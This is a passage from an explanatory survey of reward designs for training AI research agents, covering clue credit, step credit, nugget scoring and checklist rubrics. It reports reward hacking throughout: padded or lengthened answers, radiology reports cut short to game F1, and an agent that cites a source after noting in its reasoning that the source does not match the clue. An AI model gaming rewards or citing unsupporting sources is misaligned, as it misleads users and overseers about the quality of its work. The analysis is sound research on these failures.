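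One training question links a hospital charity to a city known for its stone buildings and then to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The outcome-trained agent correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission after 21 rounds, but only guessed that the city was Ottawa. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds and identified the charity, the hospital, the bus station and the city, Kingston.

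On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, the C-GRPO agent confirmed 5.2 of 10.1 statements on average, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-trained agent and 4.5 before reinforcement learning. Training rewarded this count directly, so the higher accuracy is better evidence of improvement. The agent can also cite a source that doesn't match the clue. On a question about a spy who revealed himself to a group of foreign officers, it noted in its reasoning that its source described an old acquaintance instead of the officers, but cited the source anyway.

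Each part of the check contributed to the 4-billion-parameter model's score of 17.5%. The score fell to 16.5% without the requirement to name the entities and to 15.1% without the link to the answer. Without that link, the agent learned to find entities that fit single statements but had nothing to do with its answer. The score was 13.0% with a clue-credit weight of 0.1 and 17.0% with a weight of 0.5.

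C-GRPO also improved reports, although it used only short-answer questions for training. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.0 with C-GRPO, compared with 39.3 with the outcome reward and 36.1 with E-GRPO. The gains over the outcome reward were largest for comprehensiveness and insight, at about four points each, and below one point for following instructions. This suggests that the reward, as well as the questions, affects what carries over from short answers to reports. C-GRPO's training responses included an explanation with citations for each clue, which is closer to a report than a bare answer is.

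These are small models from early 2026, and the leading models now score far higher. The results are useful for comparing rewards, but it's unclear how much of the difference would remain in a much stronger model.

### Crediting the step that found the evidence

C-GRPO still gives every word of a trajectory the same advantage, including the words in useless searches. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of steps in correct attempts produced none of the needed evidence, while 7.0% of steps in wrong attempts produced some.

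Their method, STAMP, uses citations to find the useful steps. A judge checks which cited pages support the hidden entities and relations, and a program traces each of those pages to the search or other action that first brought it up. Each confirmed entity or relation is worth 0.03, shared among its supporting pages, and a step can earn at most 0.10. If a step's credit is $c$, its advantage $A$ becomes

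$$A' = \begin{cases} (1 + c)A & \text{if } A > 0, \\ (1 - c)A & \text{if } A < 0. \end{cases}$$

A search that turned up the only sources for two facts has a credit of 0.06. This credit raises the search's advantage from, for example, 0.4 to 0.424 in a successful attempt, or from $-0.4$ to $-0.376$ in a failed one. STAMP therefore reduces the penalty on a good search in a failed attempt but never turns it into a reward, and it has no effect when every attempt in a group scores the same.

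*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the list of facts used to build each question. One question about an academic journal was built from seven facts, including that a concert tour ended in 2012 and that the film *Lincoln* came out that year. A judge finds the earliest retrieved text that supports each fact, and the turn that retrieved it earns that fact's equal share of the credit. A search that first supports two of the seven facts earns $2/7 \approx 0.29$. Earlier turns also earn credit for leading to that search, reduced by 5% per turn, so a search two turns before it gets about 0.26.

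The program then compares each step with steps from other attempts that had already found the same facts. If there are too few, it uses steps with the same number of facts, and if there are still too few, it uses all steps for the question. It adds half of this step advantage to the attempt's ordinary advantage. In a failed attempt with an advantage of $-0.4$, a search with a step advantage of $+1.5$ gets a total of $+0.35$, so training makes that search more likely even though the answer was wrong.

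Both papers tested C-GRPO on the same 30-billion-parameter base model, but each used its own training questions and recorded searches. The table gives BrowseComp accuracy in percent.

| Training | Xu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Outcome reward | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| E-GRPO | 15.9 | not tested |
| C-GRPO | 18.3 | 10.4 |
| STAMP | 20.9 | 10.8 |
| EG-GRPO | not tested | 11.1 |

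C-GRPO's large advantage did not recur in either study. One possible reason in the first study, by Xu and colleagues, is that 40% of the training questions had only one hidden entity, which leaves the agent few clues to skip. E-GRPO has done worse than the outcome reward in two comparisons by other researchers.

The evidence for the step-level methods is weaker than the ranking suggests. STAMP's gain depends heavily on its settings. Changing the maximum credit per step from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered the score to 17.9%, and raising it to 0.15 lowered it to 16.3%, both below the outcome reward's score. It's hard to see why such small changes would matter so much, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the gain. EG-GRPO beat the outcome reward on BrowseComp by only about ten questions out of 1,266. Its gains were clearer on GAIA, where the 30-billion-parameter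 model rose from 42.7% to 49.1%. Comparing steps at equal knowledge added little. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.0% on BrowseComp with that comparison and 7.9% when the program compared all steps for a question, and it did slightly better on GAIA without the equal-knowledge comparison.

### Should failed attempts earn credit?

One reason to give failed attempts partial credit is that they contain useful work. *ABSeeker* (2026), which recovers the clues by working backwards from the answer, adds that the outcome reward encourages mistakes made in correct attempts, such as discarding good evidence. However, partial credit can make a wrong answer more likely.

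Much of this conflict comes from giving one reward to the whole trajectory. Giving credit for evidence only to the search that produced it, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* does, largely avoids the conflict. Xu and colleagues tested a version of STAMP that adjusted only attempts with positive advantages. It scored 20.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 20.9% for the full method and 18.9% for the outcome reward, so most of the gain came from adjusting successful attempts.

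Whole-trajectory credit for failures doesn't always do harm, though. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the clues into two groups. Intermediate clues earn credit whether or not the final answer is right, while evidence for the answer itself earns credit only if the agent answers correctly. An agent that found the page about Spears's birthplace but answered "Houston" would get credit for identifying the perfume and the singer, but none for that page. A fact counts only if the retrieved text establishes it, and the total credit is capped.

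On 200 BrowseComp questions, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 39.2%, compared with 32.8% with the outcome reward and 34.3% before reinforcement learning. It also scored higher than the outcome-reward model on three other benchmarks, but lower on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (42.3% against 47.5%). Peng and colleagues' model was much stronger at the start than the 4-billion-parameter model that C-GRPO's designers used to test credit for failed attempts, so it may have produced fewer groups in which almost every attempt fails, where such credit does the most damage.

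A compromise is to give partial credit for the answer itself. *LexiHorizon* (2026) grades answers on five levels and multiplies a bonus for search effort by the grade, so a partly correct answer earns some of the bonus and a completely wrong one earns none, however much the agent searched.

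## Scoring a text by the facts it covers

A judge can score a long report by checking which facts from a list it contains, since there is no single answer for the report to match. Search researchers call each of these facts a nugget. They developed nugget scoring to compare finished systems, and some training programs now use the score as a reward.

### Vital facts and a length allowance

The method comes from TREC's question-answering track, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised. In a pilot for the 2003 track, systems answered 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?" Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes how an assessor scored the answers:

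1. The assessor reads all the systems' answers, along with a definition that the question's author wrote, and lists the nuggets. A fact qualifies only if the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it.
2. The assessor marks some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer must include them. The rest are acceptable but not required. (Later papers call them "okay".)
3. The assessor marks which nuggets each answer contains, counting repeats once. As Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, the match depends on meaning and not on wording.

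Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contains. Precision would be the share of the answer's facts that are on the list, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a text. Recall can't be used alone, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget in the answer, vital or acceptable, adds 100 characters to the allowed length, not counting spaces, and precision falls once the answer exceeds that length.

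If an answer of $L$ characters contains $r$ of the $V$ vital nuggets and $a$ acceptable ones, then

$$R = \frac{r}{V}, \qquad P = \min\left(1, \frac{100(r+a)}{L}\right), \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. $\beta$ was 5 in the pilot and in TREC 2003, and 3 in the next two years. Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary, but it reflected the assessors' emphasis on content and the fact that length is a crude measure of precision.

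One pilot question was "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The vital nuggets were his acting, his accident and his treatment, and the acceptable ones included his activism for people with spinal injuries. The table shows the scores of three invented answers. All three mention his acting, accident and activism, and only the third mentions his treatment.

| Answer | Characters | Recall | Precision | $F_5$ | $F_3$ | $F_1$ |
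|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 200 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Padded, same facts | 1,200 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Padded, one more vital fact | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

With $\beta = 5$, a thousand useless characters lower the score by only 0.05, while one more vital fact raises it by 0.30. Training on this score would therefore reward a system for padding its answers with text that might contain another nugget. With $\beta = 1$, the concise answer scores much higher. The pilot's results also depended on this choice. The top system averaged 936 characters per answer, and a system that averaged 165 ranked first only when precision got more weight.

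Splitting facts into vital and acceptable can also leave a score with little information. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives the example of a question about the F-16 fighter whose only vital fact was that the first F-16s were built in 1974. An answer without that fact scored 0, whatever else it contained. The median score was 0 on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003 and on 44 of 75 in 2005. Used as a reward under GRPO, such a score would produce many groups in which every answer scores 0.

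Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to classify the nuggets and weighted each nugget by how many of the ten assessors considered it vital. With these weights, most nuggets earned some credit, and far fewer questions had a median score of 0.

### Automating the list and the matching

Writing nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the work with a system called AutoNuggetizer:

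1. GPT-4o reads the documents that another automatic judge considers relevant and builds a list of up to 30 short nuggets.
2. It labels each nugget as vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
3. It reads an answer and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. It does not adjust for length, but the track limited answers to 400 words.

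One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o labeled two vital nuggets as fully supported by a sample answer: that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It labeled a third, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, as partially supported, and a fourth, that they waged wars to capture more slaves, as unsupported. The answer scores 2/4 on these nuggets.

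Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For whole systems, fully automatic scoring had a $\tau$ of 0.887 with scoring in which assessors edited the automatic nuggets and did the matching themselves. With fully manual scoring, $\tau$ was 0.727, partly because that comparison covered only 20 questions.

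Agreement on single questions was much weaker, with average values between 0.36 and 0.54. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.887 means that two rankings order about 94% of pairs the same way, and a $\tau$ of 0.49 means about 75%. Averaging over many questions cancels much of the error in a system's score. GRPO compares attempts at the same question within a group, so this averaging doesn't help it, and a scorer good enough to rank systems can still give it a noisy reward.

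Keeping the human-edited nuggets and automating only the matching raised the average agreement per question from 0.490 to 0.662. For training, this suggests using human effort on the nugget list, which a program can reuse for every attempt at the question.

### Coverage, support and density

Nugget recall doesn't measure whether a report's statements have evidence behind them, so a report can cover every nugget without citing anything. ARGUE, an evaluation framework by James Mayfield and colleagues, measures coverage and citations separately. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ARGUE's nugget recall measures how much of the needed information a report gives, while its sentence precision measures whether the report's factual sentences have proper citations. A report with a citation for every sentence can still miss most of the topic.

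Auto-ARGUE is a version of ARGUE that uses a language model as the judge. It also reports nugget density, the number of nuggets covered relative to the report's length. Suppose two reports each cover six of ten nuggets, one in 10 sentences and the other in 30. Both have a recall of 0.6, but the first has a density of 0.6 nuggets per sentence and the second 0.2.

These measures can move in different directions. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a report writer that makes its own nuggets from the retrieved documents and then finds a sentence to cover each one. An optional step that checked the candidate sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932 and nugget density from 0.392 to 0.495, but recall against human-written nuggets fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.562. Dietz and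 colleagues caution that the near-perfect citation score may come from using the same prompts to select sentences and to grade them. Crucible used no reinforcement learning, but training a model against such a judge also selects text by the judge's standards, and does so many thousands of times.

### Questions in place of statements

A nugget in the form of a statement ties the information a reader needs to one particular answer. One page may give the Statue of Liberty's height as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, which would produce two nuggets for the same fact. DoGMaTiQ, the system that Li and colleagues built, instead writes one question about the height and accepts either answer. It works in three stages:

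1. A language model summarises each retrieved document and writes up to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary.
2. The program merges questions that mean the same thing and collects their answers. It also decides whether any one answer is enough or a report must give them all.
3. A classifier ranks the questions on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the reader's goal, and keeps the top 20.

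Keeping the questions that came up most often worked worse than picking 20 at random. With the same automatic matching, rankings based on DoGMaTiQ's nuggets had a $\tau$ of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written ones. Against fully manual scoring, $\tau$ was 0.505 for DoGMaTiQ's nuggets and 0.578 for human-written nuggets, both matched automatically, so most of the disagreement came from the matching.

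Li and colleagues cite an analysis of an automatic scorer whose agreement with human rankings fell from 0.89 over 75 systems to 0.51 over the best 20. This matters for rewards because attempts by a single model are often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank than a mix of weak and strong systems.

Li and colleagues also found that a scorer can favour text from a related model. Ten of the systems in their test used Crucible, which runs on Llama. When Llama also wrote DoGMaTiQ's nuggets, those ten received inflated scores, and agreement with the human-written nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. They attribute most of the drop to this circularity, although the Llama nuggets were also less tailored to the reader.

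### From measure to reward

High agreement with human scoring is evidence that the judge is reliable on the texts compared, most of which had not been optimised against it. Training rewards any text that scores well, including kinds that no assessor has seen. If the judge gives credit for a bare list of likely facts, the model will learn to write such lists, even if no system in the original evaluation did.

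The documents that the nuggets come from also limit the reward, much as an incomplete set of gold documents limits a reward for retrieval. If all the source documents leave out a major cause of the slave trade, a report gets no credit for explaining it. If one of them contains an error, a report may get credit for repeating it.

Nugget recall also gives a passing mention the same credit as a correct explanation. If one report mentions only that rulers exchanged slaves for firearms and another explains how the exchange changed wars between states, both cover the nugget. Adding false sentences to either report wouldn't change its recall.

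Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a system called RioRAG on nugget recall. They took 10,000 questions from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, and discarded the human answers. For each question, a program retrieves web pages, and a language model extracts nuggets from each page separately and merges them into a checklist. If $s$ is the share of the checklist that an answer covers and $l$ its length, the reward is

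$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } l \le l_0, \\ s \exp\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right] & \text{if } l > l_0. \end{cases}$$

Here $l_0$ is the maximum answer length without a penalty, and $k$, $m$ and $\tau$ (a length scale, not Kendall's $\tau$) set how fast the reward falls beyond it. With the invented settings $k = 1$, $m = 2$ and $\tau = 400$ words, an answer within the limit that covers 12 of 20 nuggets gets a reward of 0.60. An answer that covers 15 nuggets but is 200 words over the limit gets $0.75 \times e^{-0.25} \approx 0.58$, so the length penalty outweighs the gain from the three additional nuggets.

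The table gives fact recall on LongFact, a test with human-readable lists of atomic facts in 38 subject areas.

| Method | Fact recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval and prompting | 49.6 |
| Best system trained by imitation | 63.2 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2 |
| RioRAG with a checklist made from whole pages at once | 37.0 |
| A 32-billion-parameter judge's overall score as the reward | 54.7 |

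RioRAG's recall was much higher with the length penalty. Without it, answers grew long while the reward hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, though the flat reward suggests that the extra text added little to the reward. The quality of the checklist mattered even more, since a checklist made from whole pages led to lower recall than plain prompting.

LongFact measures nearly the same thing as the reward, so results on a second benchmark, RAGChecker, are a useful check. RioRAG's recall there was 66.3%, compared with 62.6% for the best alternative, and its hallucination rate was 20.9%, compared with 22.6% for the next lowest. Rewarding coverage evidently didn't make this system less accurate.

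RioRAG learns only to write answers from pages that a search engine supplies. Its checklist of facts comes from the same pages, so the reward measures how fully an answer covers them, not whether they were the right pages to retrieve. If a deep-research agent chose its own pages under this reward, it would also be choosing the facts it is scored on, and it could raise its score by retrieving a few simple pages with little to cover.

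### A reward that made reports too short

Adding precision to the reward discourages false statements, but it can also discourage the model from saying much. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe the findings in chest X-rays and compared four rewards. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the medical entities and relations in a report match those in a radiologist's report. RadCliQ combines this fact overlap with other similarity measures. BERTScore compares the meaning of the two reports, and GLEU compares their wording.

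| Reward | Average characters | RadGraph-F1 | Diagnostic labels (F1) | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made them worse on every other measure. Even RadGraph-F1 rose by only about one point, much less than it did with the other three rewards. (The reward used a stricter version of the measure than the table does, which may explain part of this.)

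The likely reason is that a few safe statements can score higher on F1 than a fuller report. Suppose the radiologist's report has ten facts. A model that states only three of them, all correctly, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. If it states ten facts and gets four right, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. The shorter report scores higher, although it leaves out seven facts, any of which could matter to the patient.

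GREEN, in the last column, can fail in the opposite direction. It uses a language model to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors. Gundersen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can raise their GREEN scores by writing longer reports. They suspect that length explains some of the small lead the BERTScore and GLEU versions have over the RadCliQ version on this measure. Training with GREEN as the reward would therefore require some control on length.

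### Paying for a report only after the agent has read the data

A fluent model can also cover many expected facts without doing any research. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem when they trained agents to write weather forecasts for the continental United States. The agent writes code to examine atmospheric data and maps, and a judge model compares the agent's report with one from the National Weather Service.

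The judge's score counts only if the agent has successfully read data on both current conditions and a future time. The program rejects any report submitted before then and lets the agent continue. If the agent still hasn't read the data by its last turn, it gets a fixed reward of −0.05, which is lower than the reward for any report based on data. The agent therefore can't get a higher reward by writing a plausible forecast without reading the data, although it could still read the data and ignore it.

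The quality score combines a rating on six criteria with an F1 score for individual claims. The judge splits the agent's report and the reference report into claims and decides whether the other report supports each one, refutes it or does neither. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number supported or refuted. Recall is the share of the reference report's claims that the agent's report supports.

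In one of the trained agent's reports, the judge found four supported claims, one refuted claim and four neutral ones. Precision was 4/5, but would have been 4/9 if neutral claims had counted as errors. Ignoring them avoids penalizing an agent for true observations that the official forecaster left out, and it removes the incentive to write very short reports. But the agent can also add claims without lowering its precision if the reference neither supports nor refutes them.

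Training raised the average of six scores (two measures, each under three judges) from 0.347 to 0.438 (26%) for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.506 to 0.571 (13%) for a 27-billion-parameter one. Both were first trained on weather questions with checkable answers. Training on reports alone gave 0.423 and 0.558, so most of the improvement came from the report reward. Scores also rose under the two judges not used in training, though the relative gains were largest under the judge that was used. All the trained versions had to read the data first, so the results don't show how much that rule contributed.

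Three meteorologists labelled 100 claims to check the judges. The training judge agreed with their majority label on 63% of the claims, while pairs of meteorologists agreed with each other on 46% to 57%. Few of the judge's disagreements reversed supported and refuted. Deciding whether one forecast supports another is apparently hard even for experts, which limits how precise this kind of reward can be.

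The refuted claim in the example report described the Southeast as stable and largely dry, although the official forecast warned of severe weather there. The closing summary repeated the mistake, but the judge marked that claim as supported, probably because the rest of the sentence was right. The claim score has no equivalent of TREC's vital facts, so an error this serious lowers the score no more than getting a minor detail wrong.

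## Checklist rubrics as the reward for long reports

A rubric can give a serious error more weight than a minor one, which a plain count of supported claims can't. Each item has a weight, positive for something the report should contain and negative for a fault, and a judge model marks the report on every item. Shao and colleagues, who trained the deep-research agent DR Tulu with rubric scores, calculate the reward as

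$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $m_k$ is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. For a negative item, a mark of 1 means that the report clearly has the fault. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a perfect report scores 1, and a report with faults and no merits scores below 0.

Suppose someone asks how cities prepare for heatwaves, and the judge marks a report on these four items:

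| Item | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the warning systems of at least three cities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives evidence on whether the measures reduced deaths | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explains how the cities reach people who live alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Presents a planned measure as already in place | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.0 and the positive weights to 2.5, so the reward is 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. Correcting the error about the planned measure or adding the missing explanation would alone raise it to 0.6.

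The mark of 0.5 gives some credit for a partly satisfied item and makes ties between reports less common. *SERPO* (2026) makes even finer distinctions by using the judge's probability for each verdict. Switching to yes-or-no verdicts lowered the score by 6% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, because borderline responses then got the same reward.

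### Checklists and other ways to score a report

Nugget recall is a rubric in which every item is a fact and all items are equally weighted. A rubric can also require a comparison or an explanation, and can deduct points for errors. In practice, many rubric items are also facts, and the judge may accept a passing mention of them, as in nugget scoring.

To produce a preference score instead, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second network, a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model outputs one number without reasons. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need a large number of comparisons. A simpler alternative is to have a judge model read each response and give it one overall mark from 1 to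 10.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics, until then mainly a way to evaluate models, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Language models wrote checklists for about 40,000 medical and science questions, averaging 7.5 items each, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In a smaller experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the scores in percent.

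| | No reference answer | Reference answer available |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| One overall mark, guided by a checklist | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The judge saw the reference answer in the top row, while the model that wrote the checklist saw it in the bottom row. Adding a checklist raised the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. The judge still gave a single mark in these comparisons. Checklists written by physicians scored 34.8, about the same as the best automatic ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried marking each item separately and adding up the weighted marks, as in the formula above, but a single mark guided by the checklist did best overall.

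In another comparison, a broad checklist mattered more than importance labels or pitfalls. Training with the full checklist gave a score of 37.2, compared with 34.9 with only the essential items, 37.2 without the pitfalls, and 38.8 without the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that their automatically generated pitfalls were too vague, because a model has to guess in advance what mistakes another model will make.

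Pitfall items are also easy to word wrongly. In the weighted version, a response gains credit for satisfying a pitfall item, so the item has to describe avoiding the mistake. But one of the published samples, for a question about treating severe acidosis, describes a failure to mention the risks of overcorrection, so a judge that applied it literally would reward the omission. DR Tulu's judge could make a similar error, because its instructions are to mark how appropriate a report is by the given criterion, and they don't explain that a negative item needs a high mark when the fault is present.

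### Adding items during training

A research request usually has no reference answer, and developers can't foresee every fault in the answers they will grade. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. If the rubric's only item is that limewater turns milky, an answer with irrelevant details about acids gets the same full score as a concise one. The paper's method creates new rubric items by comparing pairs of responses.

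Shao and colleagues compare a larger group of responses and include the text that the agent retrieved. They call their method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web or a collection of scientific papers for the original question and takes the top ten results.
2. A language model reads the question and these results and writes a checklist. These items are permanent.
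3. Each time the question comes up in training, the agent makes eight attempts, each with its own searches and report.
4. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts and the current checklist and writes up to five new items. Positive items describe strengths or findings that only some reports have, and negative items describe faults.
5. GPT-4.1-mini marks every report on the permanent and the evolving items, and GRPO updates the agent.
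6. The program drops any evolving item on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the top five for the next time.

Training used about 9,000 questions. About 4,000 of these came from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and their permanent items were that dataset's checklists instead of new ones based on a search.

Here is step 6 for four reports instead of eight, with room for only two evolving items:

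| Evolving item | Marks | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a study of a warning system | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Separates planned from completed measures | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Discusses costs | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 | Removed, no room |
| Names at least three cities | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Removed, no spread |

Removing the last item does no harm in the current step, because it changes every report's score in the same way and GRPO cancels that change. It can matter later, because an item that no report satisfies yet also has no spread in its scores, so it disappears before the agent has learned to satisfy it. A negative item disappears once the fault has gone, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the fault again if it returns.

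Negative rubric items can help with faults that nobody expected. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey article, starting with one rubric item about citing the first paper in the field. The model sometimes answered with Python code. The evolving rubric then gained items against irrelevant code, and the model produced code less often than in a run with only the initial item.

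A wide spread doesn't show that an item is important or even correct. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked evolved items for 20 medical questions. They judged 39% of the items invalid when training had no validity check, most often because an item contradicted the facts or repeated another. When a frozen copy of the starting model screened new items, 5% were invalid. The model trained without screening scored lower on one of two medical benchmarks than it had before any reinforcement learning.

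### What the item writer knows that the agent doesn't

An evolving rubric is useful only if its writer can tell good reports from bad ones, so Shao and colleagues give the writer more information than the agent has. The agent writes each report using only what its own searches returned. The writer of the permanent items has results from a separate search, and the writer of the evolving items sees what all eight attempts found.

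Suppose one of the eight heatwave reports cites a study of whether a warning system saved lives. The agent missed the study in the other seven attempts, and may not have recognised its importance even when it found it. By comparing all eight reports, the rubric writer can see that the others lack the study and add an item for it. Comparing reports is also easier than writing one, so the rubric writer needn't be a better researcher than the agent.

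Retrieved text makes the rubric items more specific. An item that names particular benchmarks is harder to satisfy by accident than "discusses benchmarks", which gives credit for a vague or invented remark. Of the items written without a search, 22% contained a specific claim, compared with 56% of the permanent search-based items and 52% of the evolving ones. A model with web search rated 94%, 97% and 100% of these claims, respectively, as factually correct.

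However, comparing the eight reports won't reveal an error that all of them repeat from the same page. The instructions also call for several precise requirements in each permanent item. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) instead recommends items that each cover a single aspect, because they are easier to check. Because there are only three possible marks, a report that meets two of an item's five requirements may get the same 0.5 as one that meets four.

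### Rewards for citations, searches and format

DR Tulu's training also used three smaller rewards. The search reward is the number of search queries divided by three, capped at 1, whether or not the searches find anything useful. The format reward gives 0.5 for a properly marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one valid query. It reached its maximum early in training and had little effect after that.

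The citation reward is more elaborate. A judge model splits the report into claims and gives each one two marks:

- Recall $r$ is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
- Precision $p$ is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

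The program combines the two marks into an F1 score for each claim and averages these scores. If $\overline{F_1}$ is this average and $v$ the share of the cited source identifiers that really exist, the reward is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,v.$$

Suppose a report makes three claims. Its sources fully support the first and partly support the second, and the third needs a citation but has none. The F1 scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.56. If every identifier is real, the reward is $0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.4 \approx 0.73$. A report that cites real but irrelevant pages for every claim still gets 0.4.

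### What the full training run gained

After supervised training on recorded searches, DR Tulu had 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives its scores on four report benchmarks. In the third column, Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as item writer and judge.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | 1,000 steps, 8B judge | 1,000 steps, GPT judge | 4,000 steps, GPT judge |
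|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 72.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 53.9 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

The four scores after supervised training average 54.5, so the published average of 53.9 seems to be a mistake. The total gain is then about 11 points instead of 11.7.

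The ScholarQA score rose mostly in the first 1,000 steps, while scores on the other three benchmarks rose mostly after that. The whole run took 70 days.

Citations account for about 11 of the 16 points that DR Tulu gained on ScholarQA. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that the ScholarQA score averages coverage of the necessary points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. DR Tulu's coverage rose by 11.0 points and its relevance by 7.8, but its citation precision rose by 25.2 and its citation recall by 20.0. The citation gains also explain why DR Tulu's overall average is slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, which scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

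The result with the 8-billion-parameter judge is evidence that the method doesn't need a judge stronger than the agent. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that checklists help small judges the most. But almost all the gain with the 8-billion-parameter judge was on ScholarQA, and the other three scores rose by 1.6 points or less. Shao and colleagues describe replacing only the model that writes the evolving items, so the permanent items may still have come from GPT models.

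### Fixed checklists

In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the agent for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed checklist. The general checklist was the same for every question and covered comprehensiveness, depth, factual accuracy and coherence. The other two kinds were specific to each question, and a model wrote one kind with search results and the other without.

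| Checklist | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written with search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Nearly all of the gain over the starting point comes from ScholarQA, although the averages rise steadily from general to search-based checklists. Without ScholarQA, the average falls from 48.5 to 46.2 with the general checklist, 46.3 with the checklist written without search and 48.0 with the search-based one. Scores on ResearchQA, whose questions and checklists come from survey articles, fall in all three runs. Scores on DeepResearch Bench do too, though by only 0.1 points with the search-based checklist.

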